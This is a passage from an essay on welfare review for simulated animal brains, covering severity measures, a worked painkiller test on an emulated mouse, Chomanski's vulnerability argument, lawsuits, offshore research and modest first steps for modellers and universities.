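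Refinement would include the painkillers and surroundings that Sandberg proposes. It would also include stopping rules that no animal house could match, since software can check every neuron at every simulated second. If a simulation runs 100 times faster than life, more than eight simulated months pass between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. Automated checks would be necessary because staff could not look in on the mouse once every simulated day, as the law requires for living mice. The program should pause itself when it detects trouble.

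### Measuring severity

European reviewers judge severity by the worst-affected animal. This still makes sense for a simulation, but it would put one run and a million runs in the same category. A severity scale for simulations also needs to include the total number of simulated mouse-days at each level of distress.

To set the levels, researchers could record the relevant amygdala neurons in living mice during procedures that reviewers already class as mild or moderate, then look for the same patterns in the simulated mouse. The comparison would be only as reliable as the model. If a simulated mouse that lacked natural opioids responded to a scratch more strongly than any living mouse responds to surgery, reviewers could not place the response on the scale, and the safe rule would be to stop the run.

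A scale based on a few neurons would also tempt teams to cheat by weakening those neurons to lower their score while leaving the rest of the pain system intact. Reviewers should therefore check the mouse's behavior as well, such as whether it eats, sleeps and explores.

Reviewers should give separate estimates of how likely it is that the simulated mouse can suffer and how severe its suffering would be. Multiplying the two is useful for comparing a simulation with an experiment on living animals, but the product alone doesn't distinguish a small chance of agony from a good chance of mild discomfort. The distinction matters because painkillers may be a better remedy for one than for the other.

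### Runs that nobody calls experiments

Most of the suffering, if there is any, might occur before the first experiment, while modellers are adjusting the simulation. They try many settings, keep the best and discard the rest. Randal Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's main ethical issues. Running an imperfect emulation may be harmful, though deleting its file seems fairly harmless. If a program tests 10,000 versions of a mouse for one simulated minute each, it produces about a week of mouse life, all of it in versions with defects nobody has examined.

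A committee should review the plan for building the model as well as the named experiments, because the model might suffer while it is being built. Modellers could do most of the fitting with data from healthy animals and with the damage signals switched off. They could also add the brain's painkilling system before the pain pathways, or at the same time, so that every version with pain pathways also has a way to dampen pain.

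Laboratories also need rules for storing simulations, because anyone who copies the file of a mouse with an injured nerve can run it and start the pain again. They should encrypt these files, log each run, and delete the files when the project ends, keeping only the recordings of neural activity.

### Testing a painkiller on a simulated mouse

Suppose a university team has an embodied simulation of a mouse with a full set of pain pathways, and wants to use it instead of living mice to test a new drug for pain from nerve damage. As with living mice, the main test is whether the simulated mouse, once injured, comes to prefer the chamber where it received the drug.

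The mouse falls under the third level in the table because damage signals reach its brain and it can learn where to find relief, so the team has to apply for welfare review.

The committee would first ask how much of the work can go ahead without simulating the whole mouse. The drug is supposed to make damaged nerve fibres less excitable. The team can test that on a model of the nerve and spinal cord without a brain, and can try a thousand related compounds there with little worry about suffering. Only compounds that pass would go on to the whole simulated mouse.

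The committee would then ask whether the team could follow Sandberg's suggestion and use a mouse with no pain system. That works when pain is a side effect of a study, as in research on how a mouse relearns to walk, but it can't work here because the team wants to measure pain relief. A mouse that isn't bothered by its injury has no reason to prefer the chamber where it received the drug. The team would see no preference and could wrongly conclude that a good painkiller was useless.

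Even so, the team can answer several questions with the unpleasantness switched off. A sleepy mouse responds less to everything, which researchers can easily mistake for pain relief. The team could silence the amygdala neurons, give the drug, and check whether the mouse still walks, eats and stays awake. It could also check whether the drug restores a normal reflex in the injured leg, since this reflex doesn't depend on those neurons. The team would then give a mouse in pain only the drugs that passed these tests.

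For drugs that pass, the team needs to run the preference test with the pain system on. Saad and Bradley suggest a possible compromise: altering a digital mind so that the worst stimuli cause only mild pain, but the worse of two injuries still feels worse. An altered mouse might still prefer the chamber with the drug, but more weakly, and a weaker preference takes more runs to detect. If the alteration halved the effect size d, the team would need four times as many mice. Four mice in slight discomfort are probably better than one in serious pain, but the alteration might also change how the drug works. The committee could reasonably ask the team to test the alteration.

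Suppose the team keeps normal pain. It has only one connectome, so it makes five versions of the mouse by varying the values that the recordings leave uncertain. Each version goes through a simulated week while the injury takes effect. The team saves the five mice at that point and starts every test from the saved files. It tries three doses of the drug on each version, plus a run in which both injections are inactive, and each test lasts three days. The total time in pain is

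5 × 7 + 5 × 4 × 3 = 95 mouse-days.

If each of the 20 tests had started with a healthy mouse, the total would have been 200. A few uninjured mice would also receive the drug, as controls.

The committee might classify the injury as moderate, as it could for a living mouse, and add conditions. The program would pause if a mouse stopped eating, bit its injured foot, or showed more activity in the amygdala neurons than living mice do after the same injury. The team would first have to show that the model responds correctly to a painkiller known to work in injured mice, because otherwise the 95 days would produce no useful results.

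The decision could also depend on whether the simulation would spare living mice. If the drug company will test the drug on living mice whatever the simulation shows, the simulated pain adds to the animals' pain. The simulation spares mice only when the company agrees to drop drugs that fail in it, or when a regulator accepts its results. A committee should get that agreement in writing before it approves the preference test.

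Saad and Bradley's rule seems to rule out the final test, since the simulated mouse must enter a state that marks suffering. They discuss relaxing the rule, but the most modest version would permit suffering only in beings whose lives are worthwhile and who benefit from the suffering themselves, and the mouse does not benefit from the experiment. Anyone who approves the test has to rely on the reasoning behind animal research, in which relief for patients can justify harm to a mouse. Someone who rejects that reasoning for living mice should reject it here too, unless the small chance of suffering justifies treating the simulation differently.

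### Would the rules protect anyone?

Chomanski doubts that this kind of review would do much for simulated animals. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which you are extremely vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only that person can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulated dog would depend in this way on whoever controlled its software, for everything and for its whole existence.

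Chomanski illustrates the problem with stray kittens and puppies that will die before they can feel anything. A genie offers to save them by placing them with families. Accepting would be fine if everyone acted justly, but wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. Real people fall somewhere in between. He concludes that whether anyone may create emulated animals depends largely on the institutions that restrain the people in charge of them.

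The record of existing institutions is discouraging. Researchers who study review boards disagree about how to tell whether the boards protect anyone. Some legal scholars say American authorities enforce the Animal Welfare Act too weakly, and one argues that the Act is bad for animals. The officials who would protect simulated animals also have interests of their own, and better-organised groups may win them over.

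Chomanski prefers to protect emulated people through competition. They could earn money and hire an agency to protect them, or move to a country that treated them better. An emulated dog can't sign a contract or apply for citizenship, so he suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused simulated animals and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter abuse, and the share of damages would give people a reason to look for it.

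Chomanski concedes that these plaintiffs would profit from abuse and so have a reason to want it. A plaintiff who discovered a simulated mouse in pain might wait for the damages to grow before reporting it. Chomanski suggests that companies insuring the owners could limit this, since they would lose money on every successful claim. An insurer might well insist on automatic monitoring. A court could also pay a fixed reward for prompt reports, however long the abuse had lasted.

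A more basic difficulty with lawsuits is that a plaintiff would have to show that the simulated mouse suffered, which no court could settle. It would be much easier to prove that a laboratory ran an injured mouse without approval or switched off the monitor, but those are breaches only if a review system exists. Review and lawsuits would work better together, with a committee setting conditions and outsiders able to sue laboratories that ignore them.

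Chomanski's own account of vulnerability also gives some support to review. He points out that vulnerability comes in degrees and falls as the powerful party's discretion becomes less arbitrary. Although a simulated mouse would still have nowhere else to go, a committee can stop one researcher from making every decision about it.

### At home and abroad

Laboratories are subject to review because they need funding, permits and publications. Hobbyists need none of these, and someone who downloads a finished fly emulation can run it in secret on a laptop. Chomanski thinks people would struggle to build emulations in secret because the work takes a large staff and a lot of money, and he suggests that investigators could look for unusual energy use. That may be true of the first team to emulate a mouse, but running a copy of a small emulation doesn't require those resources.

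Developers have the best chance of controlling how an emulation is used before they release it. They could publish the animal's wiring diagram for everyone but give the working emulation only to people who agree to conditions. They could also leave inputs that signal damage out of the public version. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggests using encryption or tamper-resistant hardware to protect emulated people. Either might also help protect an emulated mouse. Chomanski replies that someone would still have to enforce such protections, and that the enforcers would be no more trustworthy than the rest of us. A skilled user could probably remove any of these safeguards, but most of the people who connected the male fly to video games did it for fun, and few of them would bother to remove a safeguard in order to hurt it.

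For today's fly simulations, the burden of such controls would outweigh the benefits, because the connectomes are already public and the programs that use them are very unlikely to feel anything. Legislators could wait until someone releases a much more faithful animal simulation and then treat deliberate torment of it like cruelty to pets, although enforcement would be similarly patchy.

Modellers can fairly complain if review slows down work that can't hurt anything. A student who changes one number in a fly model and runs it again shouldn't have to wait 40 working days. The graded levels are meant to prevent this, but committees tend to ask for more over time, and a cautious university might send every brain model to full review. The rules should define exempt work as clearly as work that needs review, and should set a deadline after which a second-level project can proceed without the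 committee's decision.

Research could also move abroad. Chomanski worries in a footnote about a race to the bottom, in which countries define abuse narrowly to attract this kind of work, and says he isn't sure how to solve it. The problem is worse for simulations than for animals because a team can send an emulated mouse to a data centre in another country in an afternoon, while moving a mouse colony takes months and requires new buildings.

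Funders can still require welfare review wherever a simulation runs, and journals can refuse papers that don't report one. Medicines regulators may have the most influence. If they accepted evidence from simulated animals only when an approved committee had reviewed the work, a company that wanted to sell its drug in Europe or the United States would gain little by running its simulations elsewhere. A company that didn't need to show its results to anyone could still avoid review.

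### What costs little now

There is a case for settling some of this before faithful simulations exist. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that useful brain emulations aren't imminent, so people have no incentive yet to discount the emulations' interests. They will have one once a laboratory has spent $100 million on an emulated mouse and a drug company is waiting for results.

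Modellers could start by publishing, with each brain model, a short list of the pain pathways, neuromodulators and forms of learning it includes. Most of them already have this information, and it would be as useful to other scientists as to a review committee. They could also log simulated time and every input that represents damage, which takes a few lines of code, and leave damage signals out of a model unless they need them for the research.

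Universities could add one question about brain simulations to their existing research ethics forms and name somebody to read the answers. Long, Sebo and their co-authors similarly recommend that AI companies appoint a person responsible for AI welfare. Funders could ask any team that plans to simulate a whole mouse when it will add pain and how it will relieve that pain. IEET's summary of Sandberg's talk calls for "virtual lab animal ethics". A few worked examples, such as the painkiller test, would give future committees a starting point.

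Full committees, licences and inspections are not needed yet, because on present evidence they would have almost nothing to review. The time to set up a full committee is when a team proposes to connect an injured nerve to a simulated mouse that can learn from what happens to it.
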